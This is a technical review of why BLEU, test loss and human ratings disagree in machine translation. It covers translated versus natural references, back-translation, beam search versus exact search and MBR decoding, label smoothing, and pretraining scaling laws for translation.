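Back-translation adds 5.7 to 10.1 points when outputs are scored against natural references, but at most 2.3 points against translated references, where it lowers the score in both directions into English. Professional translators, who rated the outputs against the source without seeing a reference, preferred the back-translation system in all four directions.

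Results on source-original sentences follow much the same pattern as Google's. For English-to-German, back-translation lowered BLEU from 33.7 to 32.3 and BERTScore, a metric that compares words using a neural network, from 0.849 to 0.843. The professionals again rated the back-translation system higher. The automatic scores alone would suggest that back-translation helps on target-original text but not on source-original text.

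Riley and colleagues produced a similar gap within a single model. They tagged each English–French training pair whose French side a classifier judged to be original, so that adding or omitting the tag later changed the style of the output. On source-original text, the model scored 44.6 BLEU in its translated style and 41.5 in its natural style, while a model trained without tags scored 43.9. Raters found the natural style more fluent than either alternative, although they often disagreed with one another. On a six-point scale for how well the meaning came across, the natural style averaged 4.72 and the untagged model 4.51. The natural style therefore produced better-rated translations than the untagged model, despite scoring 2.4 BLEU points lower.

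### Paraphrased references

If translated references cause the problem, rewriting them should help. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020, *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*) had linguists paraphrase the German references from WMT 2019 as much as possible without changing the meaning. One source sentence was a headline about church bells in Harlem falling silent as churches struggle. The standard reference keeps the English clause order, with the bells first, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems and gives the silent bells as the result.

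BLEU scores fell sharply with the paraphrased references, as expected. The system that human raters placed first dropped from 43.6 to 15.1. But BLEU's ranking of the systems moved closer to the human ranking. Among the seven best submissions, that system came sixth with the standard references and first with the paraphrases. Across all 22 submissions, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 2018 test set, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

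Freitag and colleagues then chose three systems that were likely to be misjudged when scored against standard references. One was trained only on human-translated data, one added a second model that rewrites outputs to sound more natural, and one added back-translation.

| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-translated data only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
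| With automatic rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The evidence for the paraphrases is weak because it comes from three systems separated by gaps of 0.2 BLEU. There is stronger evidence that the standard reference fails, since it ranks the worst system first by 1.5 points.

The matching phrases suggest why the paraphrases worked better as references. The winning system's most frequent four-token match with the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Matches like this depend on keeping the sentence structure of the source. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which a correct translation can hardly avoid. Using several translated references gave BLEU no clear advantage over using one, presumably because translators share the same habits.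 Raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower than the original references, so greater accuracy does not explain why the paraphrases worked better.

### Does this explain the Google result?

If larger models write more natural German, their outputs should move towards natural references and away from translated ones. Reference bias could therefore make BLEU rise on target-original test sets and stall or fall on source-original ones. The effect is also large enough, since it was 2.4 BLEU points in Riley and colleagues' experiment, and a plateau would leave BLEU only one or two points below the value expected from the loss. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites evidence that large language models translate more fluently and less literally than earlier systems. However, those models differ from Google's in training data as well as size, and the experiments on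 back-translation and tags changed the data or the style of the output, not the size of the model.

The loss results are hard to reconcile with this account. Google's larger models gave higher probabilities to the translated references, whereas a model that had simply abandoned the translators' style should have given them lower ones. But the loss calculation gives the model the reference's own earlier words, and a large model might pick up the style from them and continue it, while writing more freely when it translates without them. Ghorbani and colleagues did not report how literal their models' outputs were, so there is no direct evidence that this happened.

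BLEURT's agreement with BLEU does little to decide the question, because both use the same translated references. Other metrics that use neural networks to compare outputs with references have the same weakness. In Freitag and colleagues' tests, switching to paraphrased references raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore and from 0.78 to 0.84 for YiSi-1. Metrics trained on human ratings can also pick up bias from them, because raters have not always recognised a good free translation.

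### What human raters see

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, showed that measured translation quality depends heavily on who does the rating. They re-evaluated WMT 2020 systems with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators read whole documents and mark each error. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5, so lower totals are better. Three of the ten English-to-German "systems" were human translations, one of them a heavy paraphrase. WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the paraphrase last. Under MQM it came third, behind the other two human translations, with 1.41 error points per segment compared with 2.02 for the best machine system.

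In the same study, automatic metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with MQM when they ranked only English-to-German machine systems, and BLEU and other simple metrics did about as well as the rest. The average fell to 0.12 when the ranking included human translations. Metrics therefore ranked systems that translate in similar ways fairly well, but failed when some of the translations were better and freer. Google's models belong to one family, which is a reason to trust their scores more than the back-translation results alone would suggest.

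Newer findings are mixed. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) reports that COMET scores shift with the amount of translationese in a text, but that the ranking of systems does not. In the WMT 2025 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models judged whole systems well, but that reference-based metrics were better on individual segments, so references evidently still carry useful information. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, however, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to select outputs, and say that the human ranking will replace it.

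Metrics that need no reference would avoid the bias, but one of them, CometKiwi, disagreed with BLEU on Caillaut and colleagues' financial texts, possibly because it had little training on the subject. Edunov and colleagues suggest also measuring a language model's perplexity on the outputs, which was lower for the back-translation system in all four directions. This would be an easy way to check whether Google's larger models produce more natural text. It would not show whether they translate more accurately, because a fluent mistranslation can also have low perplexity, and mistranslation accounted for about half of the machine systems' error points in the MQM study.

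Human ratings of the released Google outputs would be the most informative test. If professionals saw steady improvement on source-original text, the stall would be in the scores and not in translation quality. If they saw no change, that would be consistent with saturation, and if they saw a decline, the larger models would be translating worse under the beam search the researchers used. The test looks feasible, since in simulations from the MQM data, 951 segment ratings per system closely reproduced the English-to-German ranking. At that rate, comparing a small, a medium and a large model would take fewer than 3,000 ratings. Models of nearly equal quality would need more, particularly because raters often disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 between pairs of MQM raters for English-to-German.

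### Machine-translated training data

Translated text can also cause problems in training, but there they show up in the test loss. When Ghorbani and colleagues trained English-to-German models entirely on back-translated text, test loss rose once the models exceeded roughly 400 million parameters. They guess that this turning point reflects the capacity of the 380-million-parameter model that generated the English side. If so, back-translation would help a large model only when a model of similar capacity had produced the data. Repeating the experiment with a smaller and a larger back-translation model would test this explanation by showing whether the turning point moves.

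Back-translation is not always harmful. In Edunov and colleagues' study, professionals preferred the English-to-German system trained on 226 million back-translated sentences. But that system was also trained on about 5 million human-translated pairs, while the Google models in this experiment were trained without any human-translated pairs.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried the reverse. They used a 327-million-parameter model to translate English documents into German, then trained new models on the result. Even the smallest reached a loss of roughly 0.16, presumably on the machine-translated text, and the models showed signs of overfitting. A loss of 0.16 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.17, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the next token. A small model can learn the patterns in one system's output because they are far more regular than those in translations by many people.

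Test loss exposed the problem with back-translated data because people had produced the test sentences. If the test set had been drawn from the back-translated pairs, the loss would probably have kept falling and nobody would have noticed the problem. Source-original references, which are themselves translations, may hide a milder version of it. Web training data contain plenty of translated text, so a model can lower its test loss by learning translators' habits, whether or not readers prefer translations written that way.

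## Why a better probability model can produce worse translations

Translated references can hide an improvement in translation quality, and decoding can prevent the improvement from reaching the user at all. The loss reflects how well a model's probabilities match the whole range of human translations, but the user sees only the one sentence that the decoder returns, which can get worse even when the match improves.

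### Eleven possible translations

Suppose a source sentence has eleven possible translations. Ten are good and paraphrase one another, and each makes up 9% of the human translations. The eleventh is bad, perhaps because it leaves out half the meaning, and makes up the other 10%. Model A has learned these frequencies exactly. Model B gives too much probability to the good translations and too little to the bad one.

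| | Each good translation | Bad translation | Expected loss | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.397 | bad |
| Model B | 0.095 | 0.05 | 2.418 | good |

Model B's loss is $-0.9 \ln 0.095 - 0.1 \ln 0.05$, or 2.418. Model A's loss equals the entropy of the data, which is the lowest possible. Yet a decoder that searches for the most probable output, known as the mode, returns the bad translation from model A and a good one from model B. These losses are totals for a whole translation, so for a 20-token sentence the 0.021 gap between them is about 0.001 nats per token, less than the random variation between Google's training runs.

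The example depends on a decoder that searches for the most probable translation. If the system instead sampled outputs from the model's probabilities, model A would return a good translation 90% of the time and model B 95%. Model B would still do modestly better because model A faithfully reproduces a bad translation in the data.

This also requires many different good translations and bad ones that are all alike. If the bad 10% consisted of five different outputs at 2% each, model A's mode would be a good translation. With $K$ equally common good translations and a single bad one, the bad one is the mode when its share is above $1/(K+1)$. This threshold is 9.1% for ten good translations and 1% for 99.

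Long sentences have a great many acceptable translations, so very little noise in the data can make the mode, the single most likely output, a bad one. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) make this argument in general form in *MAP's not dead yet* (MAP decoding means searching for the mode). With 20 good outputs and 10 bad ones, all equally likely within their group, the mode stays good until a third of the data is bad. If there are instead $2^{100}$ good outputs, which they suggest as the number of possible abstracts for a scientific paper, the mode stays good only until about 8 parts in $10^{30}$ of the data are bad.

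They also describe a case where seeking the mode helps. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, a sampled 100-word story has ten errors on average, while the most probable story has none. So the mode is a good choice when errors in the data are varied and a bad one when they are repetitive.

### Loss and BLEU across model families

In *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model. The first was the ordinary transformer, which writes one token at a time. The other two were latent-variable models, which choose a set of hidden numbers and then produce all the tokens at once. One used a simple Gaussian as the distribution for the hidden numbers, and the other used a more flexible distribution called a normalizing flow.

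The researchers trained these models on English–German and English–Romanian in both directions, and on German-to-English talks, using datasets of 197,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. They reported log-likelihood, which is the loss with the sign reversed. The table gives their English-to-German results as losses.

| Model | Loss, human data | BLEU, human data | Loss, distilled data | BLEU, distilled data |
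|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 1.77 | 24.5 | 2.36 | 24.9 |
| Transformer, base | 1.44 | 28.2 | 2.19 | 27.9 |
| Transformer, big | 1.35 | 29.4 | 2.13 | 28.3 |
| Gaussian, base | 1.51 | 15.7 | 2.44 | 24.5 |
| Gaussian, large | 1.47 | 17.3 | 2.24 | 25.5 |
| Flow, small | 1.41 | 18.2 | 2.13 | 22.0 |
| Flow, base | 1.23 | 18.6 | 2.05 | 21.8 |

Loss and BLEU ranked the transformers trained on human translations in the same order on every dataset that had more than one. This is weaker evidence than the researchers' phrase "perfect correlation" suggests, because each of those datasets had only two or three transformers. Over the course of English-to-German training, the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU was 0.93 for the base transformer, 0.83 for the Gaussian model and 0.68 for the flow model.

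Log-likelihood and BLEU no longer agreed when models from different families were compared. The base flow model had the lowest loss on all five datasets but scored 5 to 11 BLEU points below the best transformer. Lee and colleagues describe the rankings only in words, but their scores imply Spearman rank correlations between log-likelihood and BLEU of 0.36 for English-to-German, −0.32 for German-to-English, −0.43 for English-to-Romanian, −0.09 for Romanian-to-English and 0 for the talks. With only four to seven models in each comparison, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

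Two details weaken the cross-family result. When the researchers estimated likelihood, they gave the latent-variable models the true length of the reference, an advantage the transformers did not have. They also write that the base flow model had similar or worse BLEU than the base Gaussian model on four of five datasets, but in their table the flow model scores higher on four, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The Gaussian models clearly outperform the flow models only after distillation.

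The study's most striking results came from distillation, in which the researchers replaced the human translations in the training data with the beam-search outputs of a trained transformer. They still tested the models on human references. The base Gaussian model gained 8.8 BLEU points on English-to-German, while its loss rose from 1.51 to 2.44. During training on distilled data, log-likelihood and BLEU were negatively correlated for all three kinds of model, with correlations from −0.76 to −0.90.

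A likely reason is that the transformer's outputs are more uniform than human translations. A model trained on them concentrates its probability on one way of translating each sentence, which raises its loss sharply whenever the human reference uses another. This concentration helps a model that produces all its tokens at once, because the model is less likely to mix words from incompatible paraphrases. It matters less for the ordinary transformers, and distillation lowered or barely changed most of their scores.

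Because the Google models all belong to one family, these results suggest that their loss and BLEU should agree. However, the largest transformer here had 208 million parameters, fewer than Google's baseline.

### Exact search and empty translations

Beam search only approximates the mode. To find the true mode, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search. Adding a token to a partial translation always lowers its probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They applied this search to 2,169 English-to-German sentences with a standard transformer.

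| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one beam) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable output (the mode) was an empty translation. Beam search scores well here because it usually misses the mode. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences, and BLEU fell as wider beams led to shorter translations. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports that for German-to-English, search missed only about 20% of modes, even at very large beam sizes.

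An empty translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is tiny, because it needs only one token, the end-of-sentence marker. If a 30-token translation has an average probability of 0.7 per token (a geometric mean), its total probability is $0.7^{30}$, or about 1 in 44,000. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more probable. Empty modes are therefore most common for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the mode was empty almost every time. Yoshida and colleagues found the same pattern in a Chinese-to-English model, whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. The probability of the empty output fell as sentences got longer, but the probability of any single full translation fell much faster.

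Most of the drop in quality comes from length. On a subset of about half the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs as long as the beam-search translation, and exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU. They also tried length normalization, which divides a translation's log-probability by its length. This gave BLEU scores of 36.3 with 10 beams, 36.3 with 30 beams and 36.4 with exact search. More thorough search no longer lowered BLEU, although all three scores were slightly below the 37.0 that 10 beams achieved without normalization.

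Better models don't necessarily have worse modes. A larger transformer from the same group scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, 1.4 points above the standard one, and its mode was empty for 25.8% of sentences, compared with 51.8% for the standard one. The larger model came from a highly tuned competition entry, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it doesn't support the idea that lower loss makes the mode steadily worse.

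### How thinly the probability is spread

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that when a model's most probable translation (the mode) is empty, the fault lies more in the decision to search for the mode than in the model's training. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models that translate between English and German. On news text, the distinct translations in each set of 1,000 covered on average 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability. For 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences, all 1,000 were different.

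The probability is spread so thinly that even the most probable translation can be very rare, so the mode is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. For more than half of the news sentences, none of the 1,000 samples matched the beam-search output. When a set of samples included an empty translation, it included about 1.2 of them on average.

The samples were also more like human translations than the beam-search outputs were. On held-out training data, their lengths roughly matched those of the references, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. The samples' word frequencies and word order were also generally closer to those of the references. This is good evidence that the models had learned the distribution well, which is what the training loss measures. But a random sample isn't necessarily a good translation. For English-to-German news, single samples averaged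 20.5 on METEOR, a metric based on matching words, compared with 34.9 for beam search.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the whole distribution to choose one output. The system samples a set of translations from the model, then scores each one against all the others with a translation metric, as if the others were references. It returns the translation with the highest average score:

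$$y^* = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(h, y^{(s)})$$

where $h$ is a candidate, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are the samples and $u$ is the metric. In the eleven-output example, say that the metric gives 1 for identical translations, 0.6 for two good paraphrases and 0.1 for a good translation against the bad one. Under model A, each good translation has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.1, or 0.586. The bad one has 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1, or 0.19. The exact model now yields a good translation, because the good outputs support one another.

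With 30 samples and METEOR as the metric, Eikema and Aziz found that MBR raised the average score from 24.3 to 26.0 for translation between English and either Nepali or Sinhala, which have little training data. For English and German, it lowered the average from 37.1 to 34.4.

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used 1,000 samples and tried several metrics, including BLEURT. Professional translators rated the English-to-German outputs with MQM, where a lower error score is better.

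| Output | Log-probability | BLEU | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 4 beams | −11.5 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | −18.7 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | −24.4 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | −38.0 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

The translations chosen with BLEURT had far lower probabilities than the beam-search outputs and scored 5 to 9 BLEU points lower, but their weighted error score from professional raters was about a fifth lower. The human translation was the least probable and by far the best. The gain depends on the metric, since MBR with YiSi, another neural metric, had an error score of 2.45, worse than beam search. Human ratings are essential in such tests because the selected outputs may score well only because of weaknesses in the metric.

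Beam search can hide most of the gain from a better probability model, as a comparison of two model sizes shows. On a scale from 0 to 6, professionals rated beam-search output at 4.31 for a model with 93 million parameters and 4.47 for one with 375 million, a difference of 0.16 points. With MBR and the newer BLEURT, the ratings were 3.55 and 4.67, a difference of 1.12. MBR lowered the small model's rating because that model's samples were too poor, but it raised the larger model's rating.

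MBR takes a lot of computation because scoring 1,000 samples against one another requires a million comparisons per sentence. However, Freitag and colleagues found that as few as 8 random samples were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT for English-to-German.

### Translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Many current translation systems are large language models fine-tuned on translations, and probability is still an imperfect guide to quality in these systems. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) found that, with the 7-billion-parameter model TowerInstruct-Mistral, beam search with five beams scored lower on COMET than sampling ten translations and keeping the one that a reference-free metric rated best. In other Tower models, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved the translations but hardly changed how well their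 probabilities matched human ratings.

Wu and colleagues then trained the models to assign higher probabilities to better translations. They collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences, scored them with a metric, and adjusted the models so that their probabilities correlated more closely with the scores. After this training, beam search with five beams performed about as well as choosing the best of 100 samples. Bilingual raters compared English-to-Chinese outputs from before and after the training in 200 cases, preferring the new output in 106 and the old one in 32. Much of the problem is therefore that the probabilities don't track quality, and ordinary beam search can work well once they do.

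*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search consistently gave better translations than sampling with several language models. Despite the apparent disagreement, this and the previous finding can both be true, because the experiment used ordinary sampling, with no metric to choose among many candidates. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also describes search with a small beam as common practice, and cites earlier findings that quality falls beyond a certain beam size.

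The benefit of looking beyond the mode also varies from sentence to sentence. *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) sampled 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences had achieved 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates. MBR tended to help more when the model's next-token probabilities were more spread out, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 across four models. This fits the account above, although the MBR figures are somewhat inflated because COMET both selected and scored the translations.

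It is less clear whether empty modes persist. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and found an empty mode for 70.7% of prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts were general instructions rather than translation requests, and the models are now old. But the results suggest that fine-tuning on complete answers reduces the problem without removing it.

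### Label smoothing

Label smoothing raises the loss and often improves BLEU. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues remark that it hurts perplexity, because the model learns to be more unsure, but improves accuracy and BLEU. Ordinary training treats the reference token as having a probability of 1. Label smoothing gives it slightly less and spreads the remainder evenly over the vocabulary:

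$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

where $p$ is the original target probability, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. With 32,000 tokens, the even share is only about 3 in a million per token. A perfectly trained model would therefore give any reasonably likely token about 0.9 times its true probability. Its loss rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats per token, and its perplexity by about 11%.

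At any single step, this scaling leaves the order of the likely tokens unchanged, so greedy decoding would choose the same words despite the higher loss. The usual explanation for the better BLEU scores is that smoothing acts as regularization by keeping the model from assigning too much probability to the exact words in its training data, which may be noisy. If so, the improvement comes from a better ranking of the tokens, but it doesn't show up in the loss because the lower confidence adds a fixed amount to it.

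Label smoothing affects beam search because beam search compares translations of different lengths. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, point out that smoothing lowers a translation's log-probability by an additional 0.105 per token. A 25-token translation therefore loses 0.53 more than a 20-token one, which makes it about 40% less probable relative to the shorter one than it would be without smoothing. A perfectly trained model with these settings would rank the empty output above every translation longer than 121 tokens. The three researchers measured BLEU with narrow and wide beams, without length normalization.

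| Direction | 4 beams, no smoothing | 4 beams, smoothing | 200 beams, no smoothing | 200 beams, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 24.2 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| English to German | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| English to French | 38.9 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| English to Chinese | 28.6 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

With four beams, smoothing helped in three of the four directions. Going from 4 to 200 beams lowered BLEU more with smoothing than without it in every direction, as expected from the argument about length. But wide beams also lowered BLEU for the models trained without smoothing, so smoothing is only part of the cause.

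*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) also attributes empty outputs partly to smoothing, and partly to the use of one end-of-sentence token for translations of every length. Using different tokens for different lengths stopped empty outputs from scoring highest. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021), smoothing usually made the empty output beat the beam-search output more often, but a smoothing setting of 0.1 was always best for models trained with cross-entropy. The gains from smoothing are small. Freitag and colleagues' MBR models scored about 0.5 BLEU points lower when trained without it.

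### Decoding and the Google plateau

Ghorbani and colleagues trained every model with label smoothing of 0.1. If their test losses are plain cross-entropy, as seems likely, roughly 0.1 nats of the loss floors they fitted come from smoothing rather than from the uncertainty of translation. On source-original test sets, models more than 2.5 times the baseline's size had at most 0.05 nats of reducible loss left. Label smoothing, which has a mixed effect on BLEU, can therefore change the loss more than any further increase in model size would.

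The effect of smoothing on length probably doesn't explain the plateau. The researchers set length normalization to 1.0, which divides the log-probability by roughly the length. Smoothing lowers the log-probability by about the same amount for every token, so this division largely cancels its bias against long translations. Google's beam size of four is also far below the sizes at which quality collapses, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that even exact search did no harm once they normalized for length.

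Greater confidence could explain a plateau in translation quality without any fault in the search. If a larger model gives the reference token a probability of 0.90 where a smaller one gives 0.87, the loss at that position falls by 0.034 nats, but the translation stays the same if both models would have chosen that token anyway. This drop is about as large as the improvement in loss estimated earlier for the largest symmetric model on source-original text. Some of the real improvement must also come from changed rankings, but not all of it has to affect the output.

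A decline in BLEU would need a further explanation, and untuned search settings could account for a small decline. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, switching on length normalization lowered beam search's score by 0.7 BLEU points. Liang and colleagues' correction for smoothing changed scores by at most 0.3 points in either direction at a beam size of four. Settings that suit a six-layer model but not a 64-layer one could plausibly reduce the larger model's score by a similar amount, but are less likely to reduce it by several points.

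Any explanation based on decoding also has to account for the difference between test sets through the source sentences, because the decoder doesn't use the reference. Natural source sentences are harder to translate than translated ones, so they might leave the larger models' probabilities more spread out, which would make the mode a poorer choice. Ghorbani and colleagues did not report how spread out the probabilities were on either kind of text, so this is a guess.

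One easy check is whether the largest models' outputs in Google's released translations are unusually short or long on source-original text. A stronger test requires access to the models. If a mid-sized and a large model both translated the source-original sets with MBR, and professionals rated the large model's translations clearly higher, that would show that the large model had improved in ways its beam search output didn't reveal. The jump that Freitag and colleagues saw between 93 and 375 million parameters makes this result reasonable to expect, but both of their models are near or below the small end of Google's range, where beam search translations were also still improving with model size.

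## Pretraining on text that does not match the translation task

Ghorbani and colleagues trained their models only on translated sentence pairs. Developers of many newer translation systems start with a model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on a smaller set of translations. The loss on held-out translations then depends partly on the pretraining text, and developers have to decide how much of it to use and in which languages. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could rely on the loss to make that decision. For most combinations of languages, more pretraining lowered the loss and raised BLEU. For a few, the loss kept falling while BLEU fluctuated or dropped. The study was presented at ICLR 2025 as *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*.

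### The experiment

The main model was a 3-billion-parameter T5, a transformer with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. The researchers pretrained copies of it on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on English mixed with one of the others. Pretraining ran for a million steps, or about 131 billion tokens, without repeating any text. The Romanian-only run stopped at about half that because the text would have run out. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints taken at intervals to translate, so the amount of pretraining varied while the model's size stayed the same.

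They fine-tuned on three language pairs, using the full set of translations or a random sample of it:

| Task | Smallest set (tokens) | Middle set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6 million | 31 million | 3 billion |
| English to French | 42 million | 210 million | 21 billion |
| English to Romanian | 625,000 | 3 million | 312 million |

Isik and colleagues probably fine-tuned for many more than the 300 steps they report. At their batch size, 300 steps cover about 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the full German set, but they also write that fine-tuning took five to seven hours on hardware that completed a million pretraining steps in 15 to 20 hours.

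### A logarithmic law for BLEU

When the pretraining text included both languages of the pair, BLEU rose steadily with more pretraining. The researchers describe the rise with

$$\mathrm{BLEU}(D_p) = \left(\log (A \cdot D_p^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta}$$

where $D_p$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each combination of pretraining text, language pair and fine-tuning set. The expression inside the outer brackets equals $\log A + \alpha \log D_p$, so each tenfold increase in pretraining adds the same amount to it. If $\beta$ is 1, BLEU also rises by a fixed number of points each time. If $\beta$ is below 1, the gains shrink.

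For English-to-German with the smallest fine-tuning set, $\log A$ is −180.75, $\alpha$ is 9.00 and $\beta$ is 0.75. After 131 billion tokens of mixed English and German (a natural log of 25.6), $9.00 \times 25.6 - 180.75$ is about 49.6, and raising that to the power 0.75 gives a BLEU score of 18.7. The law only describes the range the researchers tested. With these constants, the predicted score is zero at about 530 million tokens and has no upper limit, although BLEU cannot exceed 100.

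The benefit of pretraining depends heavily on how many translations are available for fine-tuning. The next table shows the fitted law's predictions for English-to-German translation after a tenth of the pretraining and after all of it.

| Fine-tuning tokens | BLEU after 13 billion | BLEU after 131 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 12.5 | 18.7 | 50% |
| 31 million | 15.8 | 20.4 | 30% |
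| 3 billion | 30.7 | 32.4 | 6% |

The published constants are rounded, so the scores in the last row could be off by up to three points, but the percentages are more reliable. With the full sets, models without pretraining did about as well as pretrained ones. Pretraining therefore helps most when translations are scarce, which is also when a misleading loss would do the most harm.

Pretraining on English alone was much less useful. With the smallest German set, the fitted law gives a BLEU score of about 9 after 131 billion tokens, half the score for mixed text. BLEU still rose steadily, and so did the English-to-Romanian scores.

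Forecasts of this kind often fail elsewhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on language models in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy well with a simple law when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

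### English-to-French

The loss and BLEU did not improve together on English-to-French. Isik and colleagues fitted the loss with a separate law, $L(D_p) = E + A/D_p^{\alpha}$, whose constants are unrelated to those for BLEU. The table gives the law's values for the fine-tuning set of 42 million tokens. The losses are in units of $10^{-5}$, far too small to be nats per token, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

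| Pretraining text | Loss after 13 billion | Loss after 131 billion | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 2.95 | 2.74 | rises from about 28 to about 35 on the fitted curve |
| English only | 6.6 | 5.2 | departs from the fitted curve and sometimes drops |

With English-only pretraining, the loss fell by about a fifth, compared with 7% for the mixed text, yet BLEU stopped improving reliably. This could not be foreseen from the early checkpoints. The researchers fitted each curve to the first four checkpoints, and under the English-only fit, BLEU would nearly double with every tenfold increase in pretraining. BLEU also stopped improving reliably with the 210-million-token set, and when the pretraining text was only German or only Romanian.

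Isik and colleagues conclude that someone who looked only at the loss would decide that all these pretraining texts were worth adding. This is right about the trend in the loss, but its level is still useful for comparing the two models. After the full pretraining, the English-only model's loss was almost twice that of the model pretrained on both languages, so a developer choosing between them by loss would have picked the better translator. The loss would mislead a developer who had the English-only model, with no other model to compare, and wanted to know whether to keep pretraining it.

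The fitted floor $E$ also differs between the two models, at 3.49 for English-only pretraining and 2.72 for the mixed text, in the same units. Both models predict the same French translations, so the irreducible loss must be the same for both. The English-only model's $E$ must therefore include some loss that better pretraining would remove.

Several checks make it less likely that the break is a measurement artifact. COMET scores also fluctuated, so BLEU's strict word matching is not the whole cause. The 770-million-parameter version showed the same break on English-to-French after English-only pretraining. The brevity penalty was 1 in every experiment, which rules out the short and empty outputs that exact search produces. Outputs could still have been too long, since extra words lower BLEU's precision without triggering the penalty.

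Isik and colleagues also found that the exponential relation between loss and BLEU proposed by Gordon and colleagues does not always hold. It fit the English-to-German results reasonably well across all the pretraining texts, but in some English-to-French cases both loss and BLEU went up.

They suspect that the target language matters most because the model has to generate text in it. Pretraining on French alone worked almost as well as the balanced mixture, as did pretraining on German alone for English-to-German translation. The loss might also fall because a model pretrained on little French gets better at continuing a correct reference translation without improving as much at generating its own. But this explanation should apply equally to German and Romanian, where English-only pretraining did not break the link between loss and translation quality.

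Translation ability also doesn't have to improve smoothly during pretraining. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it learned from text in nine languages. Its early attempts to translate single words relied mostly on copying and similar spellings, and more general translation mechanisms developed later. This finding doesn't directly explain the French break, because the model was trained on many languages.

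### What "alignment" means and how to detect it

Isik and colleagues attribute the break to poor alignment, meaning a poor match between the pretraining text and the translation task. A later version of the study gives each combination an alignment score based on the languages in the pretraining text. The table shows the scores and whether BLEU followed the logarithmic law.

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | English to German | English to French | English to Romanian |
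|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and target language, half each | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Target language only | 0.8 | yes | yes | – |
| English only | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Neither language | 0 | yes | no | – |

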